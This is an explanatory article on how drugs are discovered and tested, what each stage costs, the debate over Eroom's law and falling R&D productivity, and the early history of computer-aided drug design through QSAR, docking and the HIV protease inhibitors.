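# Past promises that computation would transform drug discovery, and how they fared

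## How is a new drug found and tested, and what does each stage cost?

Drug discovery is the search for a substance that will change the course of a disease. Drug development is the long testing that follows, first in animals and then in people, to find out whether the substance is safe and whether it helps. Universities and small biotechnology firms now do much of the searching, and large pharmaceutical companies pay for most of the late-stage testing. Since the 1970s researchers have applied a series of new technologies to the search: computer-aided design of molecules, machines that make and test hundreds of thousands of compounds, the sequence of the human genome and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Advocates of each expected it to make new medicines faster and cheaper to produce. Yet Scannell estimates in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*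 that each inflation-adjusted research dollar produced about a hundredth as many new US drugs in 2010 as in 1950, with a modest recovery since.

Almost all of these technologies apply to the early, laboratory stages, but most of the time and money is spent on the later ones.

### From target to candidate

Most drugs that enter human trials are still small molecules, compounds of perhaps a few dozen atoms that chemists can synthesise and patients can often swallow as a pill. In 2025 they made up 62% of Phase I trials, the first tests in people, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The institute's parent company, IQVIA, runs clinical trials and sells health data.

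Suppose a company wants such a pill for a chronic inflammatory disease. It begins with a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug should act on. Here that is an enzyme that is overactive in patients' inflamed tissue. The enzyme has to be "druggable", meaning that some drug can alter its activity, and chemists can often determine this in the laboratory. Altering it must also change the disease, which is much harder to know in advance. The overactive enzyme may cause the inflammation or merely result from it, and if it is only a result, blocking it does little for the patient. Researchers call a target validated when they have good evidence that altering it will change the disease, and the best evidence comes from patients.

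Next the company needs a molecule that acts on the enzyme. Its biologists build a test that detects when the enzyme slows down and use it to screen a compound library, a stored collection of molecules. Any compound that shows activity is called a hit. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US Department of Health and Human Services, list other routes to a hit. Chemists can design a molecule to fit the target's three-dimensional shape or screen compounds on a computer, and some teams skip choosing a target and look for a useful effect in whole cells.

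A hit is usually a poor drug. It may bind weakly, dissolve poorly, break down in the liver within minutes or block several other enzymes. Chemists make variants, test them and build on the better ones. A variant good enough to justify further work is called a lead, and the cycle continues until one compound is potent enough, has tolerable side effects and stays in the body long enough to work. The compound the company picks for human trials is called the candidate.

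Before testing a drug in people, the company tests it in animals. Researchers want to learn how the drug affects the body, how the body processes it, and whether a potent compound is also safe. The company then sends the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with manufacturing details and plans for the trials. The trials can start if the FDA does not object within 30 days.

### Trials in people

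Phase I mainly tests safety and dose. Doctors give the drug to between 20 and 100 closely monitored people, who may be healthy volunteers or patients. A successful trial shows that people can tolerate the drug, but a trial in healthy volunteers gives almost no evidence about whether blocking the enzyme helps patients with the disease.

Phase II is the first real test of that idea. In a trial of several hundred patients, the company looks for early evidence of benefit and refines the dose. If the enzyme was only a by-product of the inflammation, the company usually finds out here, some years and tens of millions of dollars after it chose the target.

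Phase III trials enrol from 300 to 3,000 patients or more. Researchers randomly assign each patient to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and usually neither patients nor doctors know which until the end. The trial has to confirm the benefit and reveal harms too uncommon for a small study to detect. The company then applies for approval. FDA scientists review the evidence and inspect the factory, and the agency sometimes consults an outside committee. After approval, the company may run further studies, known as Phase IV, to watch for rare side effects.

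### Time, money and odds

The most transparent recent cost figures come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which estimated them from trial contracts that companies negotiated between 2000 and 2018. The table shows them alongside success rates from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which Chancellor calculated for the data firm Citeline from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. Costs are in 2018 dollars, per candidate that enters the stage.

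| Stage | Duration (months) | Cash cost ($ million) | Success rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Success rate, Chancellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical work | 31 | 11.8 | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 28 | 7.1 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 34 | 21.0 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 38 | 89.3 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 | 2.6 | 88% | 92% |
| Studies after approval | 37 | about 41 | – | – |

Companies overlap the phases, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the durations. Phase II typically starts 17 months after Phase I does, while the last Phase I work is still running. Allowing for this overlap, the model has a drug spending just under ten years between the start of non-clinical work and approval, about seven of them in trials and review. That is a fairly short estimate. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) quotes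 an average of 14 years from the initial idea to launch. Clinical development alone has also lengthened recently, from a median of 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026) figures reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Part of the increase came from the gaps between trials, which grew by three months.

Phase III is expensive because it needs so many patients. The average trial enrolled 630 people at about $53,000 each, or about $33 million in total, and companies ran nearly three such trials per drug. Phases I to III account for 68% of the cash spent on a successful drug, and non-clinical work accounts for about 7%.

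That 7% is the least reliable of these figures because hardly any data exist on what companies spend on a single compound before human trials. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated this spending using a ratio from an earlier study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and co-workers, in which pre-human spending equalled 44.6% of clinical spending. They also assumed the same 31 months of non-clinical work for every disease. If companies spend more than the ratio implies, both the share and the total are too low.

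A candidate reaches the market only if it passes every stage, so its overall chance is the product of the separate rates. Chancellor's figures give

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067

Of 1,000 candidates that enter Phase I, 473 go on to Phase II, 132 to Phase III and 73 to the regulator, and 67, or one in fifteen, reach patients. The rates that Sertkaya and colleagues used multiply to 12.5%, or one in eight. Earlier editions of the Citeline analysis gave 10.4% in 2014, the origin of the often-quoted "one in ten", then 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide rates were the same in 2025 as in 2024.

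The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease, so a drug that a company tries in five diseases and gets approved for one counts as one success and four failures. Schuhmacher and colleagues count the drug once. They compared the 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022 with the 274 new drugs those companies got approved, and found an average success rate of 14.3% per company, ranging from 8% to 23%. Their method has its own flaw, since some of the approved drugs had entered trials before 2006 and some of the 2,092 were still in trials at the end. It also covers only big, experienced firms. Their count is better for judging whether a molecule will ever become a medicine, and Chancellor's for judging whether a trial programme will succeed.

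The chance of approval also depends on the disease. In Chancellor's data, it is 19.1% for a blood-disease drug entering Phase I and 4.7% for a cancer drug, and cancer takes up a growing share of the pipeline. Companies also increasingly enrol patients in Phase I, look for early signs that the drug works, and drop candidates that show none. The Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23, and some of that fall saved companies money because they stopped before the expensive trials.

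Most drug candidates failed in trials even before any of these changes. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed the published record back to 1963 and found that 80% to 91% of candidates entering trials failed throughout that period. They attribute 77% of the failures to biology, because the drug did not work, was not safe or behaved badly in the body, and the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. Several of them belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments or to firms that sell alternatives, and the paper argues for those alternatives, but its failure rates agree with other published estimates.

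### Why the price of a new drug can be $161 million or $4.5 billion

Published estimates of the cost of one approved drug range from $161 million to $4.54 billion. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotechnology investor in The Century of Biology, attributes this spread to disagreement over which of three costs to include: the cash spent on the drug itself, the cost of the drugs that failed, and the cost of capital.

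In Sertkaya and colleagues' model, taking one drug through every stage costs $172.7 million in cash, the sum of the cost column in the table. Companies also have to pay for the drugs that fail, so the model divides the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. That chance is 58% for Phase III, which raises the cost from $89 million to about $154 million. It is only 8.5% for non-clinical work, which raises the cost from $11.8 million to about $139 million. A company has to pay for roughly twelve non-clinical programmes to get one approval, but for fewer than two Phase III programmes. With failures included, the total rises to $515.8 million and the non-clinical share from 7% to 27%.

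Economists also count as a cost the return investors could have earned by putting their money elsewhere. Sertkaya and colleagues set that return at 11% a year above inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent halfway through non-clinical work, about eight and a half years before approval, grows to about $2.54 by the time the drug reaches the market. A dollar spent halfway through Phase III, under two years before approval, grows to about $1.24. Including this cost raises the total to $879.3 million and the non-clinical share to 40%.

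The early stages account for 7% or 40% of the cost of a drug, depending on the definition, and people who argue over whether faster discovery would matter often use different definitions.

Critics have long objected to including the cost of capital in estimates of what a drug costs to develop, since no company ever writes a cheque for it. It makes up nearly half of Joseph DiMasi's much-cited estimate, which the Institute for Policy Innovation, a US think tank, breaks down into $1.395 billion of actual spending, failures included, and $1.163 billion for the cost of time. The objection is fair if the question is how much cash left the company. But the cost of capital matters when investors choose between projects, because a return in ten years is worth less to them than the same return in five. A shorter timeline would reduce this cost directly.

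Studies that include the same components still disagree, though by less. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found that estimates that account for failures ranged from $944 million to $2.8 billion. Much of that threefold gap comes from differences in the data. DiMasi's team used companies' own confidential figures and put the cash cost of clinical trials at $339 million per drug. Sertkaya and colleagues used contracts and got $117 million, though they warn that missing early and non-US trials may have lowered their estimate. Large companies also report higher costs than the industry as a whole. Moran (2025), in *Report shows increased pharma innovation despite rising R&D costs*, gives the consultancy Deloitte's 2024 average for these companies as $2.23 billion.

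Average development costs are misleading because a few expensive drugs raise them. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median drug cost $150 million in direct spending, $193 million including the cost of capital, and $708 million including the cost of failed drugs as well. The mean, with capital and failures included, was $1.31 billion, but it fell to $950 million without two unusually expensive drugs.

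A small biotechnology firm often sells its drug, or itself, to a large company after Phase II, so it never pays for Phase III. Up to that point, non-clinical work makes up about 30% of its cash spending, according to The Century of Biology. Cheaper discovery is therefore worth a good deal to such a firm, even if it barely reduces the total cost of the finished drug.

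## Has drug research really become less productive?

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst covering drug companies, and several colleagues published "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency". For each year since 1950, they divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved by the amount the industry spent on research. This ratio had halved about every nine years, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They called the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost.

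Other people had noticed a slowdown long before, and Scannell cites a 1980 Nature article on what was slowing drug innovation. The law implies that a research dollar bought about a tenth as many new drugs in 1980 as in 1950.

### The law and its arithmetic

A drug counts towards the ratio if it is a new molecular entity, whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before, or a new biologic, a medicine such as an antibody that living cells produce. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) point out in *Counting Clinical Trials* that the spending figures come from PhRMA, the trade association of the large US drug companies. Scannell and his co-authors adjusted these figures for general inflation. No good price index exists for clinical trials, so the ratio also falls if the costs of nurses, scanners and hospital beds have risen faster than other prices.

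The sixty years from 1950 to 2010 contain 60 ÷ 9 = 6.67 halvings, which makes the total fall

2^(60/9) = 2^6.67 ≈ 102

A small change in the halving time changes this total a good deal. Halving every 9.5 years gives an 80-fold fall, and halving every ten years gives a 64-fold one. The 2012 paper gave a fall of about 80-fold, which *AI and the future of pharmaceutical research* (2021) quotes, while Scannell's later chapter gives roughly a hundredfold. Both figures are compatible with halving "about every nine years". If the halving time was exactly nine years, the number of drugs per dollar fell by 7.4% a year and the cost of each drug rose by 8% a year after adjusting for inflation.

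*Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* puts the ratio at about ten drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1970s and less than one by 2000. This roughly matches Eroom's law, which predicts a tenfold fall over thirty years.

Research tools improved enormously over the same decades. Scannell lists DNA sequencing, automated screening, X-ray crystallography (which reveals the three-dimensional shape of proteins) and computational chemistry among the techniques that researchers adopted widely or that became orders of magnitude cheaper. The first human genome sequence took more than ten years and $3 billion. By the mid-2010s, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, a laboratory could sequence a genome in a few days for about $1,000. By then an ordinary smartphone also had about ten times the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that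 beat the world chess champion in 1997. If a lack of cheap tools had been holding drug research back, the ratio should have risen.

### What an approval is worth

The number of approvals held at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending kept growing, so Eroom's law almost entirely describes rising cost per drug. It therefore matters whether a drug approved in 1960 is comparable to one approved in 2010, and in some ways it is not.

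Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Many drugs then left the market, according to *Biotech questions* (2024), an industry blogger's list of open problems. The early counts therefore include some drugs that did little for anyone, which makes the ratio for the 1950s too high. But if half the drugs of 1950 were worthless, the fall to 2010 would still be fifty-fold instead of a hundredfold, which removes only one of nearly seven halvings. To account for the whole fall, 99 of every 100 would have to have been worthless.

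Drugs approved in the same year also differ greatly in value. On 26 August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer that has spread. It doubled median survival in patients who had already had one treatment, according to Hume (2026), in *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*. Sixteen days later the FDA approved floretyrosine F 18, a radioactive tracer that helps doctors tell a returning brain tumour from the after-effects of treatment. Each counts as one approval in the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). Scannell's example of this skew is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which let billions of people return to normal life, whereas most new drugs offer slight gains and earn little. When a few products provide most of the value, the number of products can greatly overstate or understate the benefit to patients.

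The count also leaves out new uses for old drugs. Humira, an antibody for autoimmune diseases, has nine FDA-approved uses, and companies have to pay for trials to win each one. The ratio of approvals to spending includes the money spent on those trials but counts only the first approval. Companies that put a growing share of their budgets into extra uses would look less productive even if patients benefited just as much.

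The best measure of drug research's output would be the health it produces, counted in years of life gained and weighted by their quality. *Biotech questions* reports no known attempt to compare the industry's research spending with any such measure. Scannell thinks a precise comparison is impractical because doctors take years to learn how best to use a new drug, and surgery, diagnosis and other drugs change in the meantime. Nobody can therefore say whether a research dollar buys less health than it did in 1960. Most of the debate over Eroom's law is about drugs per dollar, which is a stand-in for health per dollar.

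### Whether the spending figures can be trusted

If approvals held roughly steady while the ratio fell a hundredfold, annual spending must have grown about a hundredfold after inflation. The law holds only if that growth is real. Durvasula and her co-authors, three Stanford researchers, call the evidence for declining productivity "quite thin". They object that the spending totals come from a trade association and that outsiders cannot check the company data behind DiMasi's estimates of cost per drug.

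They then tested a different measure of effort, the number of clinical trials. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had argued in 2020 that trials were multiplying while new drugs were not, based on a count of every article tagged as a clinical trial in PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers. Many of those articles are reviews that only discuss trials. The indexers also change how they use the tag, which appears on 19,937 papers from 2005 but only 7,518 from 2006. Official trial registries are no better for measuring trends, because companies often register old studies in bulk. Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug company, posted 804 studies to the US registry in 2014, but only 72 of them had begun that year.

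Durvasula and colleagues at Stanford read and labelled about 3,000 abstracts by hand. They used those labels to develop and check instructions for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had these models label many more abstracts, and trained smaller language models on the results. The smaller models, whose false positive and false negative rates were both below 5%, sorted 1.8 million papers from 2010 onwards and found about 150,000 reports of drug trials in people. The number of reports per year and their quality, as judged by citations, barely changed between 2010 and 2022. Sertkaya and colleagues had already found that the cost of trials and of drug development stayed about level from 2000 to 2018. From these two results, Durvasula and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out that productivity has been stable since 2010.

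This is good evidence against a continuing decline, but it does little to refute Eroom's law. The trial counts begin in 2010, when the decline also stopped on Scannell's measure. The finding of stable costs covers only the last ten of the law's sixty years. The Stanford team criticizes the spending data for the earlier decades but offers no replacement, and the errors in those data would have to be enormous to account for the whole fall. If PhRMA exaggerated spending threefold in 2010 and reported it accurately in 1950, the true fall would still be more than thirtyfold.

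Trial counts are also a rough guide to spending, because they include new trials of drugs already on the market and count a 50-person study the same as a 5,000-person one. Another measure of industry activity did grow. Citeline counted 5,995 drugs in development in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. Those totals include laboratory-stage projects, many of which are dropped before any trial that a journal could report.

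### The upturn after 2010

In "Breaking Eroom's Law" (2020), a study that the Boston Consulting Group paid for, Michael Ringel and colleagues identified 2010 as the turning point. According to Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) on *Journal Club*, a podcast from a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology, the study's main result was that the cost of each new drug stopped rising and held roughly steady for the following decade.

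The number of approvals rose more clearly. The FDA approved 209 new drugs from 2000 to 2008 and 302 from 2009 to 2017, an increase from about 23 a year to about 34. It approved 59 in 2018, which is still the record. It approved 46 in 2025, according to FDA data in *Futuristic data charts*, a fact sheet from the contract research company Charles River. Scannell judges that approvals have roughly doubled since 2010. Durvasula and colleagues found only a small rise in new molecular entities between 2005 and 2021, most of it in the last two years of that period, so the size of the increase depends on which drugs and years are included.

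Drugs per dollar improved much less, because spending grew too. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said the ratio has "bumped around flat" since 2010. *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a personal recalculation from FDA and PhRMA data, puts it at about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars between 2012 and 2015 and slightly higher since. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) used the 2012 to 2023 accounts of the 200 largest drug companies to estimate a cost of more than $3.5 billion per new drug, or under 0.3 drugs per billion dollars. It describes a recent stabilisation but expresses doubt that a lasting recovery has begun. Even doubling the ratio would only return it to about its 2001 level, undoing one of the halvings since 1950.

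Timing may also explain part of the flat stretch. The usual ratio divides this year's approvals by this year's spending, although companies paid for much of the work years earlier. While spending grows at a steady rate, this lowers every year's ratio by the same proportion and does not affect the halving time. When growth slows, the ratio improves even if research does not. If spending grows by 8% a year, the figure from ten years ago is 46% of today's, and if it grows by 5%, the figure is 61%. Moving permanently from 8% to 5% would therefore raise the ratio by about a third within ten years, even if each dollar still led to exactly as many drugs a decade later. Growth does seem to have slowed by about that much. If approvals have doubled in fifteen years and the ratio is flat, spending has also doubled, which means it grew by just under 5% a year. Some of the decline in productivity may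 therefore have continued after 2010 without showing in the ratio.

The number of eligible patients per new drug has also fallen as approvals have risen, Scannell reports, citing Ringel and colleagues. He attributes this partly to companies working more on rare diseases, where genetics has made it easier to match a drug to the patients it can help, but he does not estimate how much of the fall this explains. The incentives for this work are older than the rise in approvals. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity for drugs against diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The number of drugs the FDA designated as qualifying nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010, according to *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration*. High prices can make even a tiny market profitable. Lenmeldy, a treatment for an inherited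 brain disease that affects about 50 newborns a year in the United States, has a list price of $4.25 million, so treating all of them at that price would bring in about $200 million a year.

If drugs per dollar have been flat and each drug suits fewer patients, then the number of patients a research dollar can reach has kept falling since 2010. But that number is a poor measure of benefit. Spinraza, for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, and Trikafta, for cystic fibrosis, treat small groups but help each patient far more than a slightly better blood-pressure pill would help each of the millions who might take it. The shift to rare diseases may make the industry's record look better than it is, depending on how much health these drugs add, which nobody has measured.

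The latest approval figures are strong. The FDA had approved 40 novel drugs in 2026 by 11 September, and Hume counted 46 by mid-October, half of them with new mechanisms. At that pace the year would end with about 58, one short of the record. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 new therapies in the third quarter, including several first treatments for extremely rare diseases.

IQVIA reports that research funding was high in 2025 but lower than in 2024, and that spending by large companies slowed. Citeline's count of drugs in development fell by 3.9% to 22,940 at the start of 2026, its first fall since the mid-1990s, partly because the firm changed how it collects data. If spending in 2026 matches that of 2025, drugs per dollar will rise by about a quarter in one year. But approvals vary by that much from year to year, and these drugs come from research that companies paid for over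 the past decade or more.

### Returns to investors

Investors measure productivity in money, and on that measure the decline started much later. Scannell calculated return on equity, a year's profit divided by the owners' capital, for US drug and biotechnology companies. Accountants normally write off research spending in the year it occurs, but he treated it as a long-term investment, like a factory, so that profits are set against the research that led to them. Returns stayed high from the 1960s until about 2000, even as the number of drugs per dollar collapsed, because profits grew fast enough to cover the rising cost of each drug. Returns have since fallen to about the level of other industries. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but now it spends more on research than it makes in profit.

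A related measure is the internal rate of return, which is in effect the interest rate a company earns on its research budget from later profits. The best-known series, from Deloitte, covers large companies and relies on their forecasts of future sales, so its results depend partly on how optimistic those forecasts are.

| Year | Return, all drugs | Return without GLP-1 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | – |
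| 2019 | 1.8% | – |
| 2023 | 4.3% | – |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 7.0% | 2.9% |

Over ten years, $100 grows to $262 at an annual return of 10.1%, but to only $120 at 1.8%. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports that returns rose during the pandemic, lost that gain by 2022, and then recovered. The 2025 return of 7.0% is still below the 11% a year above inflation that Sertkaya and colleagues assumed investors expect. Scannell told Lubroth that recent returns were probably below the industry's cost of capital.

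Part of the long fall may come from how analysts choose the companies. A company often joins the sample after a big success and then tends to drift back towards the industry average, so a group of famous companies can decline while the industry as a whole does not. This caution applies to Deloitte's group, but less to Scannell's return on equity, which covers nearly all US-listed drug and biotechnology companies and has also fallen since 2000. The two financial measures are consistent with drugs per dollar for the decade to 2010, but not for the forty years before it, when investors prospered, or for the 2010s, when drugs per dollar levelled off and Deloitte's returns kept falling.

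The recent recovery in returns comes almost entirely from GLP-1 drugs, the diabetes and obesity medicines that imitate a gut hormone. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* calculates that without them, the 2025 return would be lower than in 2024, and forecast peak sales would average $353 million per drug, down from $370 million.

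## What did computer-aided drug design promise in the 1980s, and what did it deliver?

The number of new drugs per research dollar had been falling for about thirty years when computers reached the chemistry departments of drug companies. Kubinyi, in *The Changing Landscape in Drug Discovery*, recalls that when he joined the industry in 1966, he and his colleagues made a few compounds a week at most. Their biggest problem was getting them tested by the pharmacologists, who were still busy with compounds from previous weeks. Computer-aided design was meant to help chemists choose better compounds, so that they could make fewer and expect more of them to work.

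### The promise

*Searching for Cancer Drugs by Computer* (Science News, 1974) is an early report of the idea. Researchers were trying to get computers to learn to sort compounds by whether they had a given property, which would now count as machine learning. The magazine wrote that the technique "may be useful in finding cancer drugs", as Garcia de Jesus (2024) recounts in *50 years ago, computers helped speed up drug discovery*.

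In a 1980 paper in *Science*, chemists at Merck, a leading US drug company, described a system for building molecules on a screen and rotating them in three dimensions. On 5 October 1981, *Fortune* ran a cover story titled "Next Industrial Revolution: Designing Drugs by Computer at Merck". Some people date the intense interest in the field from that article, according to *Computational Methods in Drug Discovery* (Sliwoski, Kothiwale and colleagues, 2014).

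Rival companies adopted computer-aided drug design before it was proven. Clark (2006), in *What has computer-aided molecular design ever done for drug discovery?*, quotes a 1991 observation that every major drug firm doing research in the 1980s had brought in computational chemistry. Eli Lilly bought a Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of the time, and home-computer users read in COMPUTE!'s *Supercomputer Medicine* (1990) that the machine should speed up the company's research.

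Entrepreneurs also built companies on the idea. Agouron Pharmaceuticals started in San Diego in 1984, and Vertex Pharmaceuticals in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1989. In a 1998 Harvard Crimson article, *Start-Ups at Cutting Edge of Science Innovations*, Nash compared Vertex's approach to a locksmith's. If chemists know the exact shape of an enzyme, they can design a molecule to jam it, as a locksmith can cut a key from scratch to open a lock.

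### Predicting activity from a formula

The oldest method needs no knowledge of the lock. In the early 1960s the American chemist Corwin Hansch and his postdoctoral researcher Toshio Fujita looked for a formula that would link a compound's simple chemical properties to its effect. Chemists call such a formula a quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR. A common form of the Hansch equation is

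log(1/C) = −a(log P)² + b log P + ρσ + c

C is the concentration of the compound that produces a chosen effect, such as stopping bacteria from growing, so a potent compound has a high log(1/C). P measures how readily the compound dissolves in fat compared with water. Chemists find it by shaking the compound with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and dividing its concentration in the octanol by its concentration in the water. σ measures how strongly an added chemical group pulls electrons towards itself, which affects how the molecule interacts with its target. Later versions of the equation added terms for the size of the group.

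The equation has a squared term because a drug must cross both watery fluids and fatty membranes, and a compound that dissolves much better in one than the other gets stuck. Activity peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, at log P = b/2a. If a is 0.25 and b is 1, the best compound has a log P of 2, meaning it is a hundred times more concentrated in octanol than in water.

To use the equation, chemists make perhaps twenty variants of a compound, measure C for each, and find the values of a, b, ρ and c that best fit the results. They can then estimate the activity of variants nobody has made. Scientists at Kyorin, a Japanese company, did this with a family of antibiotics, using a related equation with terms for the size of the added groups. After testing compounds with one change each, they used the equation to predict that a compound combining two changes would be ten times as potent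 as the same compound without its fluorine atom. They made it and found it sixteen times as potent. The compound, norfloxacin, reached the market in 1984.

Most such models did less well. Kubinyi, who spent much of his career on them, writes that researchers derived thousands, but that even those that fitted their own data well often predicted new compounds poorly. Researchers had many properties to choose from and few measurements, so the best-fitting equation often had terms that happened to match errors in the data. A model built on one family of molecules also can't be used to predict how a different family will behave. The lasting effect was on how chemists think. When an interviewer asked Robin Ganellin, a prominent British medicinal chemist, which development had most advanced the field, he named Hansch's work on the balance between fat and water.

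### Fitting a molecule to a protein

Structure-based design, the method behind the locksmith comparison, begins with the shape of the target. Biologists insert the gene for the target protein into bacteria or other cells, which produce the protein in quantity. They then purify the protein and grow it into crystals. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal, and its atoms scatter the rays into a pattern of spots. The crystallographers use the pattern to calculate a map of the protein's electrons, then fit its chain of atoms into the map. John Baldwin, who led the work on carbonic anhydrase at Merck, said in the American Chemical Society's televised seminar *Molecular Modeling in the Discovery of New Drugs* (1993) that his team needed detail of about two ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.

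Chemists then look for a molecule that fills the pocket where the protein does its work. In docking, a program places a molecule in the pocket in thousands of positions, orientations and folded shapes and gives each a score. A typical score is a weighted sum:

estimated binding energy = w₁ × hydrogen bonds + w₂ × attraction between charges + w₃ × contact between greasy surfaces + w₄ × bonds that can no longer rotate

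The developers set the weights so that the scores match measured values for known complexes. A company can dock a library of stored compounds and test only those with the best scores, or its chemists can design a new molecule to fit the pocket.

Drug designers rarely relied on a single round of design. They made the molecule, measured how well it bound, grew crystals of the protein with the molecule inside, and compared its actual position with the model. Jonathan Greer of Abbott Laboratories told the American Chemical Society audience that this cycle was the most powerful form of the method, because chemists could see why a design had failed. The cycle required a protein that would crystallise. Many drug targets sit in cell membranes and crystallise badly, and Baldwin conceded in 1993 that this limited the method.

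### Why scoring is hard

Docking programs became fairly good at predicting a molecule's position but remained poor at judging how tightly it binds. Clark reports that by 2006 they reproduced the position seen in crystals in about 80% of cases, but their scores rarely matched measured binding strength.

Chemists measure binding strength by the dissociation constant K, the concentration of free drug at which half of the target molecules have a drug molecule attached. A smaller K means tighter binding. The binding energy is

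ΔG = RT ln K

where R is the gas constant, 0.001987 kilocalories per mole per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. For two compounds, the difference in energy is RT ln(K₁/K₂). At body temperature, 310 kelvin, RT is 0.616 kcal/mol. If one compound binds ten times as tightly as the other, the difference is

0.616 × ln 10 = 0.616 × 2.303 = 1.42 kcal/mol

An error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the predicted energy means a tenfold error in binding strength, and an error of 2.8 kcal/mol means a hundredfold error. If a program with a typical error of 1.4 kcal/mol predicts that a compound will bind at 10 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre), the true figure could easily be 1 or 100 nanomolar.

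An error of that size is small compared with the quantities involved. A compound with a K of 1 nanomolar, typical of a good drug, has a binding energy of about −12.8 kcal/mol, so 1.4 is 11% of the total. That total is the difference between larger numbers, because the drug and the pocket lose their contacts with water when they bind to each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the new contacts release 60 kcal/mol and that losing the old ones, along with the freedom to move, takes 47. An error of 3% in the first number alone would make the predicted binding almost twenty times too strong or too weak.

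Proteins also move. Baldwin's team studied molecules that block carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps produce the fluid inside the eye, and found that lengthening one side group by one carbon atom improved binding about fivefold. Crystal structures showed that the longer group had pushed aside one of the enzyme's amino acids and driven out a water molecule. Most docking programs treated the protein as rigid and often ignored the water, so they would have missed both effects. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2017) still listed displaced water among the unsolved problems of docking a quarter of a century later.

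### What the computer contributed to six drugs

Captopril, a blood-pressure drug approved in 1981, belongs in the history of structure-based design rather than of computing, although Sliwoski and colleagues name it among the earliest drugs that owe their discovery largely to computer tools. Miguel Ondetti and David Cushman, at the drug company Squibb, started from a peptide in the venom of a Brazilian viper. The peptide lowered patients' blood pressure by blocking angiotensin-converting enzyme, which raises it, but it had to be injected. Crystallographers did not solve the enzyme's structure until 2003, so Ondetti and Cushman guessed that its pocket resembled that of a digestive enzyme whose structure was known. They drew a model on paper and designed small molecules to bind the zinc atom that both enzymes contain. Replacing one acidic group with a sulphur-containing one raised potency about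 a thousandfold.

Computation played a definite but limited part in the design of dorzolamide, Merck's eye drop for glaucoma. Merck had a compound that existed in two mirror-image forms, one of which bound the enzyme carbonic anhydrase about a hundred times as tightly as the other. Crystal structures showed that the better form sat in the enzyme's pocket in a strained shape, and quantum-mechanical calculations estimated the strain at about 1 kcal/mol. Further calculations suggested that adding a methyl group, one carbon atom with three hydrogens, would remove it. The chemists added the group and shortened a side chain so the molecule wouldn't be too greasy. The calculations helped them make these changes without weakening the binding, but the improvement was less than twofold, with a K of 0.37 nanomolar against 0.61 for the better form of the original. Doctors already knew that blocking the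 enzyme helped, because they had given glaucoma patients carbonic anhydrase inhibitors as pills since the 1950s. Dorzolamide earned $617 million in 2005.

The HIV protease inhibitors are the best evidence for the method. HIV produces many of its proteins in long chains, which its protease enzyme must cut up before the virus can infect new cells. Before anyone had solved the enzyme's structure, John Erickson and his colleagues at Abbott reasoned that its pocket had two identical halves and that an inhibitor could have the same symmetry. They tested the idea on a computer by fitting such a molecule into the protease of a chicken virus. Their first compounds were weak, and later ones bound tightly but reached the blood poorly when swallowed. Abbott worked on that problem for years before developing ritonavir, which regulators approved in 1996.

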